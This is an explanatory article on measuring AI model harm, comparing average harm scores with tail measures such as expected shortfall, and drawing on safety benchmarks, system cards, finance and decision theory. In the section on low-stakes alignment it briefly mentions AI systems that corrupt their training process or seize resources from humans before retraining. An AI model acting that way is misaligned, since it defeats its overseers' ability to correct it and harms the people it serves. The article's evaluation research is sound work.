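# Average harm scores and tail-focused safety metrics for AI models

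## What does an average harm score measure, and what is a tail measure?

AI companies and outside researchers test models for harmful behaviour. In a typical test of a language model (a system that writes text in reply to text), they send it a few hundred or a few thousand requests, grade the replies for harm, and report one number. This is usually an average, either the mean harm score or the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply. Averages make models easy to compare, but a model whose replies are always slightly harmful can have the same average as one whose replies are nearly always fine but occasionally extremely harmful.

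A tail measure describes only the worst few outcomes. Banks and insurers have long used such measures for financial losses, where one very bad year can matter more than twenty ordinary ones. Tail measures are still unusual in AI testing. In *SHARP*, a study of socially harmful output from eleven language models, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) argue that evaluations still rely mostly on averages, and that these hide rare but severe failures.

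### How a harm score is made

Testers start with a set of prompts, the requests they will send. They collect a response to each one, often a single response, and a judge grades it. The judge can be a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), but in recent work it is usually another language model with written grading instructions. Judges make mistakes, which is a bigger problem when failures are rare. Finally the testers average the grades. Write $x_i$ for the harm score of the $i$-th of $n$ responses, and the mean is

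$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

Many judges give only a pass or a fail, so every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and the mean is the share of responses that failed. When the prompts are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training, researchers call this share the attack success rate; elsewhere they usually call it the violation rate. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) calculated the attack success rate on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. Three language models judged each response, which counted as harmful if at least two labelled it a harmful disclosure.

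Small choices, such as how to combine several judges' grades, can change the result. Suppose three judges score a response 0, 0 and 1. A majority vote gives 0, and a plain mean gives 0.33. Abhishek and colleagues used the log-sum-exp, a smooth compromise between the mean and the maximum that gives more weight to the most severe grade. With their settings, the same three grades give 0.78.

An attack success rate also depends on its cut-off. The judge in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) grades responses from 1 (strict refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. A response graded 4 contains explicitly prohibited content but does not raise the attack success rate.

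### What the published numbers count

Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, report a mean safety score, which is a harm score turned upside down. A refusal earns 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. The prompts cover 335 kinds of risk that the team drew from laws and company policies, with two prompts per risk in each of four languages, so each model faces 2,680 prompts. Across 14 models the overall score ran from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. (The two perfect scores are about filters. Moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached either model.)

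AI companies publish similar figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the main figure for harmful requests is the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the response did not help with the requested harm. The prompts span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company or developer puts in front of a conversation) and 99.53% with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, claude.ai. The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, uses the same metric.

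*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses a much narrower test set of 270 scenarios in which someone gives a harmful instruction to a language model that controls a care robot. The violation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model complies. The mean over 72 models was 54.4%, but rates ranged from 6.3% (about 17 of the 270 scenarios) to 98.1%.

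### Which query arrives, and which response the model samples

Harm scores vary with the query and with the response the model happens to produce. A language model generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next piece and using them to draw one at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and full instructions on the next. The amount of randomness is adjustable, and Dimino and colleagues found that increasing it raised both the rate of successful attacks and the severity of what the models disclosed.

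The per-query harm probability $p(q)$ is the chance that a response sampled from the model for a fixed query $q$ is harmful. The expected violation rate on a test is the average of $p(q)$ over its queries, and quite different sets of $p(q)$ can have the same average. For example, in a set of 100 queries, every query might have a 5% chance of a harmful response, or five queries might always produce one and the other 95 never. A test with one response per query would find about five failures in either case.

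Repeating the test would tell the two worlds apart. Where five queries always fail, the same five fail again. Where every query has a 5% chance, mostly different ones fail, and any particular query fails twice running only once in 400 times. The usual way to write this down is to split the variance of the harm score $X$ into a part that comes from the query $Q$ and a part that comes from sampling:

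$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[X \mid Q]\big) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Q)\big].$$

With pass-or-fail scores, the total variance is 0.0475 in both worlds. It comes entirely from sampling in the world where every query is a little risky, and entirely from differences between queries in the world with five bad ones. The two worlds differ greatly for a user who can retry. In the first, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response, so 20 attempts at any query give a 64% chance of at least one. In the second, 95 of the queries stay safe however often anyone asks.

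Some published tests run each scenario more than once. Anthropic's test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) for Fable 5.1 has sixteen scenarios with ten separate conversations each, and the score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The simulated user's messages also vary between conversations, so differences in the results don't come only from resampling the model. A single pooled score would still lose most of what the repetition could reveal, because sixteen bad conversations out of 160 could be one in every scenario, or ten in one scenario and six in another.

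The choice of queries can change an average harm score far more than chance does. OpenAI's main metric for prohibited content, not_unsafe, is based on whether a response breaks the relevant policy. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI used language models to grade this. By GPT-5.6, it was running the check on conversations chosen because its existing models handled them imperfectly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

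For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tried to estimate the rate of policy violations in ordinary use, starting from real conversations with an earlier model. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not break its harassment policy, which is roughly one violation in 2,100 outputs. That is an average over something close to the deployment distribution, the mix of queries and conditions a model meets in real use. A score on hand-picked hard conversations is an average over a different population, and converting one into the other requires knowing how common the hard conversations are.

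### How often, and how bad

A violation rate counts every failure equally, from the mildest to the worst. In the care-robot test, helping someone steal supplies and delaying an emergency response each count as one violation. In a milder example that Anthropic gives from the Fable 5.1 results, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged responses like this for their procedural detail, even though many of them discouraged drug use.

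Graded scores look like the remedy, and they are only partly one. A mean of 0.5 on *AIR-BENCH Live* could come from a model that half-answers everything, or from a model that refuses half the prompts and fully complies with the rest. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for small language models, uses a judge with the same three possible scores but also reports the harmful, safe and ambiguous shares separately, which settles the question. (In that study a 0.5 means "ambiguous", so it isn't quite the same 0.5.)

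Dimino and colleagues weight each harmful disclosure by severity: 1/3 for low, 2/3 for medium and 1 for high. Their full score also accounts for disclaimers and for disagreement among the judges, but it is still an average. On the severity weights alone, three low-severity disclosures count as much as one high-severity disclosure.

*AIR-BENCH Live* gives full compliance the same score whether the prompt is about academic dishonesty or weapons, because the score measures how completely the model complied. A harm score that stops at 1 can only roughly represent severity, meaning the damage done in the world. Abhishek and colleagues use their scores to order responses from less to more harmful and do not offer them as estimates of real-world harm.

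### Four ways to summarise the same scores

Let $X$ be the harm score of an outcome drawn at random from the distribution the tester cares about. The mean, $\mu = \mathrm{E}[X]$, gives every outcome the same weight.

A quantile is a level that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed. For a share $\alpha$, such as 95%, it is the smallest level that qualifies:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

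In finance, this number is called the value at risk. It marks where the worst 5% begins but doesn't show how bad things get beyond that point.

Expected shortfall fills that gap. It is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%, and it also goes by conditional value at risk (CVaR) or tail value at risk. In symbols it is the average of all the quantiles above $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u \, du .$$

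With a finite set of scores, the tail measure can be calculated without the integral by averaging the worst 5% of scores. For the 901 prompts in *SHARP*, that means averaging about 45 scores per model.

The exceedance probability is the chance that an outcome is worse than a stated level $t$, written $P(X > t)$. The tester chooses the level and finds the share of outcomes beyond it, whereas a quantile starts with a chosen share and gives the level. For example, an attack success rate that counts only grades of 5 on a five-point scale is an exceedance probability with $t = 4$.

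If harm scores only put responses in order, the spacing between scores is a convention, and stretching the top of the scale would not change which responses are judged worse. It would change means and expected shortfalls, possibly enough to reverse the ranking of two models. It would not change the exceedance probability, as long as the threshold moved with the scale, or the order of models ranked by a quantile.

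### One hundred responses from two models

Suppose testers collect 100 responses from each of two models. Every response from model A scores 0.05, a trace of something undesirable. Model B scores 0 on 95 responses and 1, the maximum, on the other five.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance of a score above 0.5 | 0 | 5% |

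The means are equal. B ranks as safer by the quantile, because 95 of its 100 responses score 0 and the five failures lie just past the quantile's cutoff. A sixth failure would raise B's quantile from 0 to 1, but its mean only to 0.06. Expected shortfall and the exceedance probability are both higher for B, the model with the severe failures. Expected shortfall is the average score among the worst five responses, and the exceedance probability is how often a response scores above 0.5.

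Model B also shows why the exact definition of expected shortfall matters. Abhishek and colleagues define it as the mean of all outcomes at or above the quantile. This equals the average of the worst 5% when scores are continuously distributed. But B's quantile is 0 and all 100 of its responses score 0 or higher, so the formula averages all of them and returns the ordinary mean, 0.05. Many harm scores are 0 whenever a model refuses most requests, so it is safer to define expected shortfall as the average of the worst 5% of responses, counting tied scores only until the 5% is full.

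With pass-or-fail grades, expected shortfall adds no information beyond the failure rate. If a pass scores 0 and a failure scores 1, a failure rate of $p$ gives an expected shortfall over the worst 5% of $p/0.05$, up to a maximum of 1. Fable 5.1's failure rate of 5.33% without a system prompt would give an expected shortfall of 1, and its rate of 0.47% on claude.ai would give about 0.09.

To learn more, testers need to either use a judge that grades severity or sample each query many times and treat the per-query harm probability $p(q)$ as the outcome. With the second approach, the table above describes the two worlds from earlier. In column A, all 100 queries carry a 5% risk, and in column B, five queries fail every time.

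## When does an average mislead, and when is it the right number?

Take two new models, A and B, and suppose this time that harm has a proper unit, so that 1,000 units really are a thousand times as bad as one. Model A does 1 unit of harm in 2% of its conversations. Model B does 1 unit in 1% of its conversations and 1,000 units in one conversation out of 100,000. The true means are equal:

$$\mu_A = 0.02 \times 1 = 0.02, \qquad \mu_B = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.00001 \times 1000 = 0.02 .$$

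Half of B's expected harm comes from failures that an ordinary test will almost never catch. If testers draw 1,000 prompts from real use, the chance that they see no severe failure is $(1 - 0.00001)^{1000}$, or about 99%. B then scores around 0.01 and looks twice as safe as A. In the other 1% of tests, one severe failure adds 1 to the mean over 1,000 prompts, so B scores around 1.01 and looks fifty times as dangerous as A. Over many tests, B's scores average out to the correct value of 0.02, but no single test gives a score close to it.

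| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean harm per conversation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Usual result of a 1,000-prompt test | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| True mean if the score stops at 1 | 0.02 | 0.01001 |
| Minor failures in a million conversations | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Severe failures in a million conversations | 0 | about 10 |

### How B's severe failures disappear

Capping each harm score at 1 hides a severe failure even when testers see it. If one severe failure turned up among the 1,000 prompts, B's average capped score would rise from about 0.010 to 0.011, and B would still look roughly half as harmful as A.

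Graded scales usually have the same problem, because the worst harms score only a few times higher than minor ones. The severity weights of Dimino and colleagues, for example, span only a factor of three. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a 0–100 rubric for the harm that could follow when a computer-use agent (a model that operates a computer's programs and files) misreads an instruction. An easily reversible mistake gets 25 and permanent data loss gets 100, so averaging these scores would treat four easily reversible mistakes as equal to one permanent loss.

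Pass-or-fail scores ignore severity, so they also hide whether a response is more severe than its prompt. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared prompts and responses that people had labelled on a four-step severity scale from safe to high. They found that 61% of responses were less severe than their prompts, 36% were equally severe, and 3% were more severe. Some of that 3% were responses to harmless prompts that added harmful detail nobody had requested. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) objects that an attack success rate combines severity, degree of compliance, the resources the attack requires and sensitivity to settings in one number, and recommends reporting them separately.

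The size of the test is a separate problem that a better metric would not fix. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Finding no failures in 1,000 queries is hardly any evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000.

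At that volume, rates that look negligible produce many events. B's severe failure happens about ten times in a million conversations and about 10,000 times in a billion. The chance of at least one in the first million is $1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10^6}$, or 99.995%. The average is correct here, but readers can mistake a small rate for a small number of events unless they multiply it by the number of conversations. Aviation regulators also account for exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the US limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. For deliberate attacks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests plotting success against the number of repeated requests, which would distinguish a robust model from one that only has a low risk per attempt.

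Some losses also cannot be repaired afterwards, and then it matters how the harm is spread over time. Suppose an organisation can repair up to 500 units of damage a month and starts each month afresh. At 10,000 conversations a month, A does about 200 units of harm every month, which the organisation can repair. B does only about 100 in most months, but in roughly one month out of ten a severe failure takes the damage past 1,000 units, far more than the organisation can repair.

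### The risk-neutral reply

A risk-neutral decision maker wants the lowest expected harm, however it is distributed. Expected harm is an average, so for this decision maker the problems above come from the score and the sample, not from averaging. The capped score does not measure harm, and 1,000 prompts are too few to estimate the mean. If both problems were fixed, A and B would correctly come out equal.

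This position is stronger than it may sound. Suppose someone dislikes B's concentrated failures so much that they would rather deploy a third model, which does 1 unit of harm in 2.1% of conversations. Over a million conversations, that model's expected harm is 1,000 units higher than B's. If a unit is a life, they need a very good reason to accept 1,000 more expected deaths in order to spread the harm across more conversations in smaller amounts.

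*Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson's survey of the philosophy on this subject, makes the same point about expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which people weigh how good or bad each outcome is by its probability. In this theory, a catastrophe counts only through its badness and its probability. The survey also reports a definition by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that isolates what is in dispute. Of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the more catastrophic is the one with more deaths and a lower probability. Model B fits this definition because it replaces half of A's harm, a 1% chance of 1 unit, with a 0.001% chance of 1,000 units, and the expected harm from that half stays at 0.01.

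One can give priority to preventing a catastrophe without treating the concentration of harm as bad in itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 die, and the certainty that 200 die. He would give priority to the first. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) explains that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. A risk-neutral decision maker can accept this reasoning. If the collapse of a society is a further harm, it belongs in the harm score, and the mean will then rank the first problem worst without a tail measure.

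Concentrating risk can even be preferable to spreading it. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available planes is defective. Each person's risk is one in four however they split up. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then there is almost no chance that some of them survive to mourn the others.

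Survey evidence doesn't show a general dislike of concentrated losses either. Rheinberger and Treich tabulated 19 results on choices involving lives. Thirteen pointed towards accepting the more catastrophic option, three towards avoiding it, and three were mixed. The choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are a poor guide to what people would want in a real disaster. Still, most of this evidence weakens the argument that tail measures are justified because society is averse to catastrophe.

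### Measuring expected harm directly

Some researchers have taken the risk-neutral route and tried to estimate expected harm itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do it for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. For each type of attack $j$ they calculate

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_{\text{success},j} \times h_j ,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success},j}$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the expected harm of a success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. The formula includes the volume of use, and $h_j$ has no ceiling, so it avoids two of the problems above. What it needs is data. Their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime damage is about \$500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to propose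 a number at all.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit of harm, where one is available, would let companies hold quite different dangers to the same standard and divide their safety effort consistently. They also observe that regulators, at least for deaths, seem to use several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single expected value.

For grading model responses, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a metric of the same name:

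$$\text{Expected Harm} = \text{Severity} \times \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{Model Response}).$$

The second factor is the chance that a user who has the response can carry out the harmful act. This chance falls as the act requires more expertise, equipment or time, or faces more legal obstacles. A language model labelled both severity and difficulty on scales from 1 to 5, and people verified the difficulty labels. Chen and colleagues object that existing tests treat every non-refusal as equally dangerous, regardless of how hard the act is to carry out.

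When the prompts of an existing safety benchmark were sorted by severity and by how hard they were to execute, attacks succeeded least often on the requests that were hardest to execute. For one open-weight OpenAI model, at the middle severity level, the attack success rate fell from 34.4% on the easiest requests to zero on the hardest. Yet most harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations were easy to execute, with average difficulty scores of 1.13 and 1.35. The prompts in four common benchmarks scored 1.47 times as high on average, which is another way test prompts differ from real use.

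Chen and colleagues put probability back into the harm score, but their severity scale is still capped. If B's minor failure gets a 1 and its severe failure a 5, and both are equally easy to carry out, B's mean is 0.01005 against A's 0.02, and B again looks twice as safe. The four benchmarks also had very few prompts from the top of the scale. Their average severity was between 2.2 and 2.4, with standard deviations of about half a point. The metric follows the risk-neutral idea, but as implemented it would miss the risk from model B's severe failure.

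### When average performance is enough

In the post *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when averages suffice. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In that situation, only the model's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model.

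Developers in this setting train the model on decisions as they come up, so they don't have to foresee every tricky case. When the inputs change, the model does badly until the developers retrain it, but this does little harm because each decision is minor.

The formal version follows a model through $T$ decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost compared with another choice, counting its later consequences. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. The goal is for the model's total utility to stay within

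$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model, one that acts as people intend, would have achieved. Dividing by $T$ gives a shortfall per decision of order $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which halves whenever the deployment becomes four times as long. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for convex problems, where training has no false summits to get stuck on. Neural networks are not convex, and for them Christiano offers only a heuristic argument.

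Whether good average performance is enough depends on $\rho k$, the total damage a model can do before anyone retrains it. It is enough if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose retraining B takes 100,000 conversations, during which it has one severe failure on average. If people can recover from the loss of 1,000 units, they can retrain the model and do well in the long run. If 1,000 units is everything they have, they can't recover, so they have no long run over which to average the loss. Christiano's examples of high stakes are AI systems that corrupt their training process or seize resources from humans before retraining can change their behaviour.

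Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, but things still go badly wrong because nobody understands what the AI systems are doing at each step. An average harm score would reveal this problem only if the judge could recognise the harm in a single step.

The risk-neutral reply is consistent with high stakes, because $\rho$ is a difference in expected utility and can include an irreversible loss at its full size. But when the stakes are high, we can't learn the size of the expected harm in the usual way, by deploying the model, counting its failures and correcting it.

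### Why the sample mean usually comes out too low

Suppose testers accept the reply and build a harm score without a ceiling. They may then be dealing with a heavy-tailed quantity, one whose largest values are rare but so large that they dominate the total. The textbook case is the Pareto distribution,

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge \theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest possible loss. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how fast large losses become rare, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. (The tail index $\xi$ is $1/\alpha$.) The mean is $\alpha\theta/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ is above 1.

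Set $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.15$, which is roughly the exponent behind the saying that 20% of the people own 80% of the land. The mean is 7.67 but the median is only 1.83. The share of losses below the mean is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha}\right)^{\alpha} = 1 - \left(\frac{0.15}{1.15}\right)^{1.15} \approx 0.90 .$$

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) also observes that over 90% of outcomes look better than the true average. Someone who has seen only a handful of losses will probably greatly underestimate the risk.

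Averaging more losses helps less than one would expect. When $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, and the suitably rescaled error of the sample mean approaches a skewed stable distribution instead of a normal one. *On the density of the supremum of a stable process* (2011) gives a formula for the probability that this distribution is positive, which here equals $1 - 1/\alpha$. In large samples, the sample mean therefore falls below the true mean with probability close to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.15$ that is 87%, and it does not approach 50% as the sample grows.

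The typical error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)}$, which at this exponent is $n^{-0.13}$. Halving the error takes about 200 times as much data, compared with four times as much if the variance were finite. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) tabulates how many observations it takes to match the stability of a mean of 30 draws from a bell curve. For one-tailed stable distributions, it takes 737 at an exponent of 1.5 and about 1.9 million at 1.25.

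The sample mean is still unbiased, because its many modest underestimates balance a few enormous overestimates, as in the tests of model B. B is a mild case because its harm never exceeds 1,000 units, so its variance is finite. Even so, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true mean takes about 4,900 conversations for A and 2.5 million for B.

Capping the score would remove these difficulties, which may be part of its appeal. The sample mean of a score between 0 and 1 is stable at any reasonable test size, but it doesn't estimate the mean of the uncapped harm. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes the same objection to trimming outliers, which steadies the average by leaving out the observations that matter most for the expected loss.

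### When the mean is infinite

At $\alpha \le 1$ (a tail index of 1 or more) the Pareto distribution has no finite mean. Any sample still has an average, but that average tends to climb without limit as the sample grows. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds one dollar to the expected payoff, making it infinite, but few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

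This happens with real losses. Chen and Wang collect estimates of $\alpha$ from many fields. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both nuclear accidents and cyber risk. In data on banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, six of eight business lines had estimates below 1. None of these estimates measure AI failures, though cyber losses are close to one of the main worries about AI misuse.

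Real losses are finite, because there is only so much money and only so many people. Chen and Wang still defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit the data better and that imposing a limit can give varying or even misleading answers. For example, suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 0.7$ and a minimum of 1, and every loss above some maximum is counted as equal to that maximum. The mean is 208 if the maximum is a million and 1,668 if it is a billion. The estimate of expected harm grows eightfold because of an assumption about events that may never have happened, and no amount of ordinary data will show which maximum is right.

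*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) shows that a more diversified portfolio of independent Pareto losses with infinite means has a larger tail probability. The average of ten such losses is more likely to exceed a high level than a single loss is, although people normally rely on averaging to make extreme values less likely. The result holds whatever the decision maker's attitude to risk.

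### What still speaks for tail measures

Some arguments for tail measures fail if only the expected total harm matters. For example, large-scale deployment does not by itself require a tail measure, because multiplying the mean harm per conversation by the number of conversations gives the expected total. Some people would still rather avoid harm concentrated in a few events, even when the expected total is the same. That preference is a value judgment on which reasonable people disagree, and survey results mostly conflict too.

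The need to estimate the mean is another matter, because here the risk-neutral decision maker needs the tail for their own purposes. For any level $t$, expected harm splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}[X] = P(X \le t)\,\mathrm{E}[X \mid X \le t] + P(X > t)\,\mathrm{E}[X \mid X > t].$$

With $t$ at 1 unit, each part of model B's mean is 0.01. An ordinary test estimates the first part well but usually returns zero for the second. Testers who want the whole mean have to estimate the second part separately, from the probability of exceeding the threshold and the average severity beyond it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* similarly recommends estimating the exponent of Pareto losses first and calculating the mean from it, since this works better than averaging the data directly. Extreme value theory addresses whether a fitted tail can also forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

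A second reason is that testers rarely have a common unit of harm like the one in the A and B example. To calculate expected harm, they must decide how many minor disclosures equal one death, or how much worse 5,000 deaths are than 50. For an exceedance probability, they need to agree only on a threshold. The California and New York laws on frontier AI already contain one. Anterola and colleagues report that both laws define catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Estimating the chance of crossing that threshold is hard, but it doesn't require agreement about how bad each outcome beyond it would be.

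Minimising the mean is no longer useful when the mean is infinite or depends mostly on where someone set the maximum. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of observations in such cases. Quantiles and exceedance probabilities remain finite and meaningful, but expected shortfall does not, because the average of the worst 5% of losses is infinite whenever the mean loss is.

It is harder to judge whether the mean is the right number when losses are irreversible. In principle, a risk-neutral decision maker can include such losses in the harm score at full value, and the mean will then account for them. In practice, nobody knows the full value, and there may be no second chance after the first such failure. Decision makers can therefore reasonably ask for a limit on the probability that the loss happens before they can correct the model. A and B both have a mean of 0.02, but over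 100,000 conversations the probability of a 1,000-unit failure is zero for A and 63% for B.

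## What does expected shortfall add, and can it be controlled?

Bank regulators used to set the capital that banks hold against trading losses using a quantile of those losses, called value at risk. They replaced it with expected shortfall because the quantile has two faults, both of which matter for AI systems that fail rarely.

One fault of a quantile is that it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If an AI system has a 4% chance of a loss each month, the 95% quantile of its monthly loss is 0, whether the loss is one unit or 1,000.

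The other fault appears when an organisation adds up its risks. Suppose it runs two systems that fail independently, each with a 4% chance of causing one unit of loss.

| Total loss in a month | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16% |
| 1 | 7.68% |
| 2 | 0.16% |

The chance of a month without loss is now below 95%, so the 95% quantile of the total is 1. These two systems each have a measured risk of 0 but a combined measured risk of 1, so an organisation could report zero risk by assessing them separately.

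Expected shortfall does not have this problem. For one system, the worst 5% of months consists of the 4% with a loss and another 1% without, which gives 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. For both together it is

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 2 + 0.0484 \times 1}{0.05} = 1.032 ,$$

which is less than 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, because the two systems rarely fail in the same month.

### Coherence and the Basel rules

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Daouia and Stupfler (2025), in *Risk measures beyond quantiles*, state them for a risk measure $M$ and uncertain losses $X$ and $Y$:

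- Adding a certain loss $a$ raises the risk by exactly $a$: $M(X + a) = M(X) + a$.
- Multiplying every loss by $b \ge 0$ multiplies the risk by $b$: $M(bX) = b\,M(X)$.
- If $Y$ never exceeds $X$, its risk is no higher: $M(Y) \le M(X)$.
- Pooling creates no extra risk: $M(X + Y) \le M(X) + M(Y)$.

The quantile has the first three properties but can violate the last, as the two systems show. Expected shortfall and the mean both have all four, so coherence is a reason to prefer expected shortfall to the quantile but not to the mean. The properties also require additive losses, such as money or deaths, so they matter little for a harm score that only ranks responses.

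The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, announced the change from value at risk to expected shortfall, citing the need for "prudent capture of 'tail risk'". The final version of its standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall. Daouia and Stupfler report that regulators in the EU, the UK, Australia and Canada chose expected shortfall at 97.5% to replace value at risk at 99%.

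For losses that follow a bell curve, that switch barely changes the measure, from 2.33 standard deviations to 2.34. For Pareto losses with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, it raises the measure from 10 to about 12.6. The new rule therefore requires more capital where the tail is heavy.

The Basel Committee's current rule, *Internal models approach*, requires banks to calculate expected shortfall every day and calibrate it to a period of stress. To find that period, they must look back to at least 2007 for the twelve months in which their portfolio would have lost most. For some risks it cannot model, a bank must propose a stress scenario, and if the supervisor rejects it, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. Banks still use value at risk, however, to measure the risk that borrowers default.

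### A formula that turns the tail into an average

The definition of expected shortfall is awkward to use in training. It requires finding the quantile first and then averaging everything beyond it, but the quantile moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that handles both steps at once. It rests on the formula

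$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X) = \min_{c}\left\{ c + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\max(X - c,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 95%, the expression in braces is a level $c$ plus 20 times the average amount by which losses exceed it, counting losses below $c$ as zero. Raising $c$ by a small amount $d$ adds $d$ to the first term and subtracts about $20\,d\,P(X > c)$ from the second. This lowers the total as long as more than 5% of losses exceed $c$, so the total is smallest when $c$ is the 95% quantile. There it equals the quantile plus the average excess over it within the worst 5% of losses, which is the expected shortfall.

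For the two pooled systems, $c = 0$ gives 20 × 0.08 = 1.6, $c = 1$ gives 1 + 20 × 0.0016 = 1.032, and $c = 2$ gives 2. The minimum, 1.032, is the correct expected shortfall, and it occurs at the quantile, $c = 1$. The formula also handles tied scores correctly. For the model with 95 responses scored 0 and five scored 1, it gives 1, whereas averaging every score at or above the quantile gave 0.05.

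For a fixed $c$, the expression is an ordinary average, so developers can estimate it from a random batch of examples and train the model to reduce it, adjusting $c$ along the way. If each loss is a convex function of the quantities being adjusted, as it is for an investment portfolio, the problem is convex and a minimum is easy to find. With neural networks, training may not find the minimum, but the method works the same way as it does for a mean.

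The formula is also useful for control, because its value at any $c$ is an upper bound on the expected shortfall, so keeping that value below a limit at just one $c$ keeps the expected shortfall below the limit too. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Conformal Risk Training*. Conformal methods use past examples to choose a threshold with a guarantee for the next example, without assuming a particular distribution shape. The standard method controls only a mean, so Yeh and colleagues fix $c$ in advance, replace each loss $L$ with $c + \max(L - c, 0)/(1-\alpha)$, and control the mean of the result.

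Their guarantee holds for any number of examples $N$, but controlling the tail closely takes many more examples than controlling the mean. As a safety margin, the method adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss. If losses run from 0 to 1 and $c$ is 0, that example adds $1/(N+1)$ when controlling the mean and $20/(N+1)$ when controlling the expected shortfall of the worst 5%. Keeping the addition to 0.01 takes 99 examples for the mean and 1,999 for the expected shortfall. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on tumour images and battery storage, not on language models.

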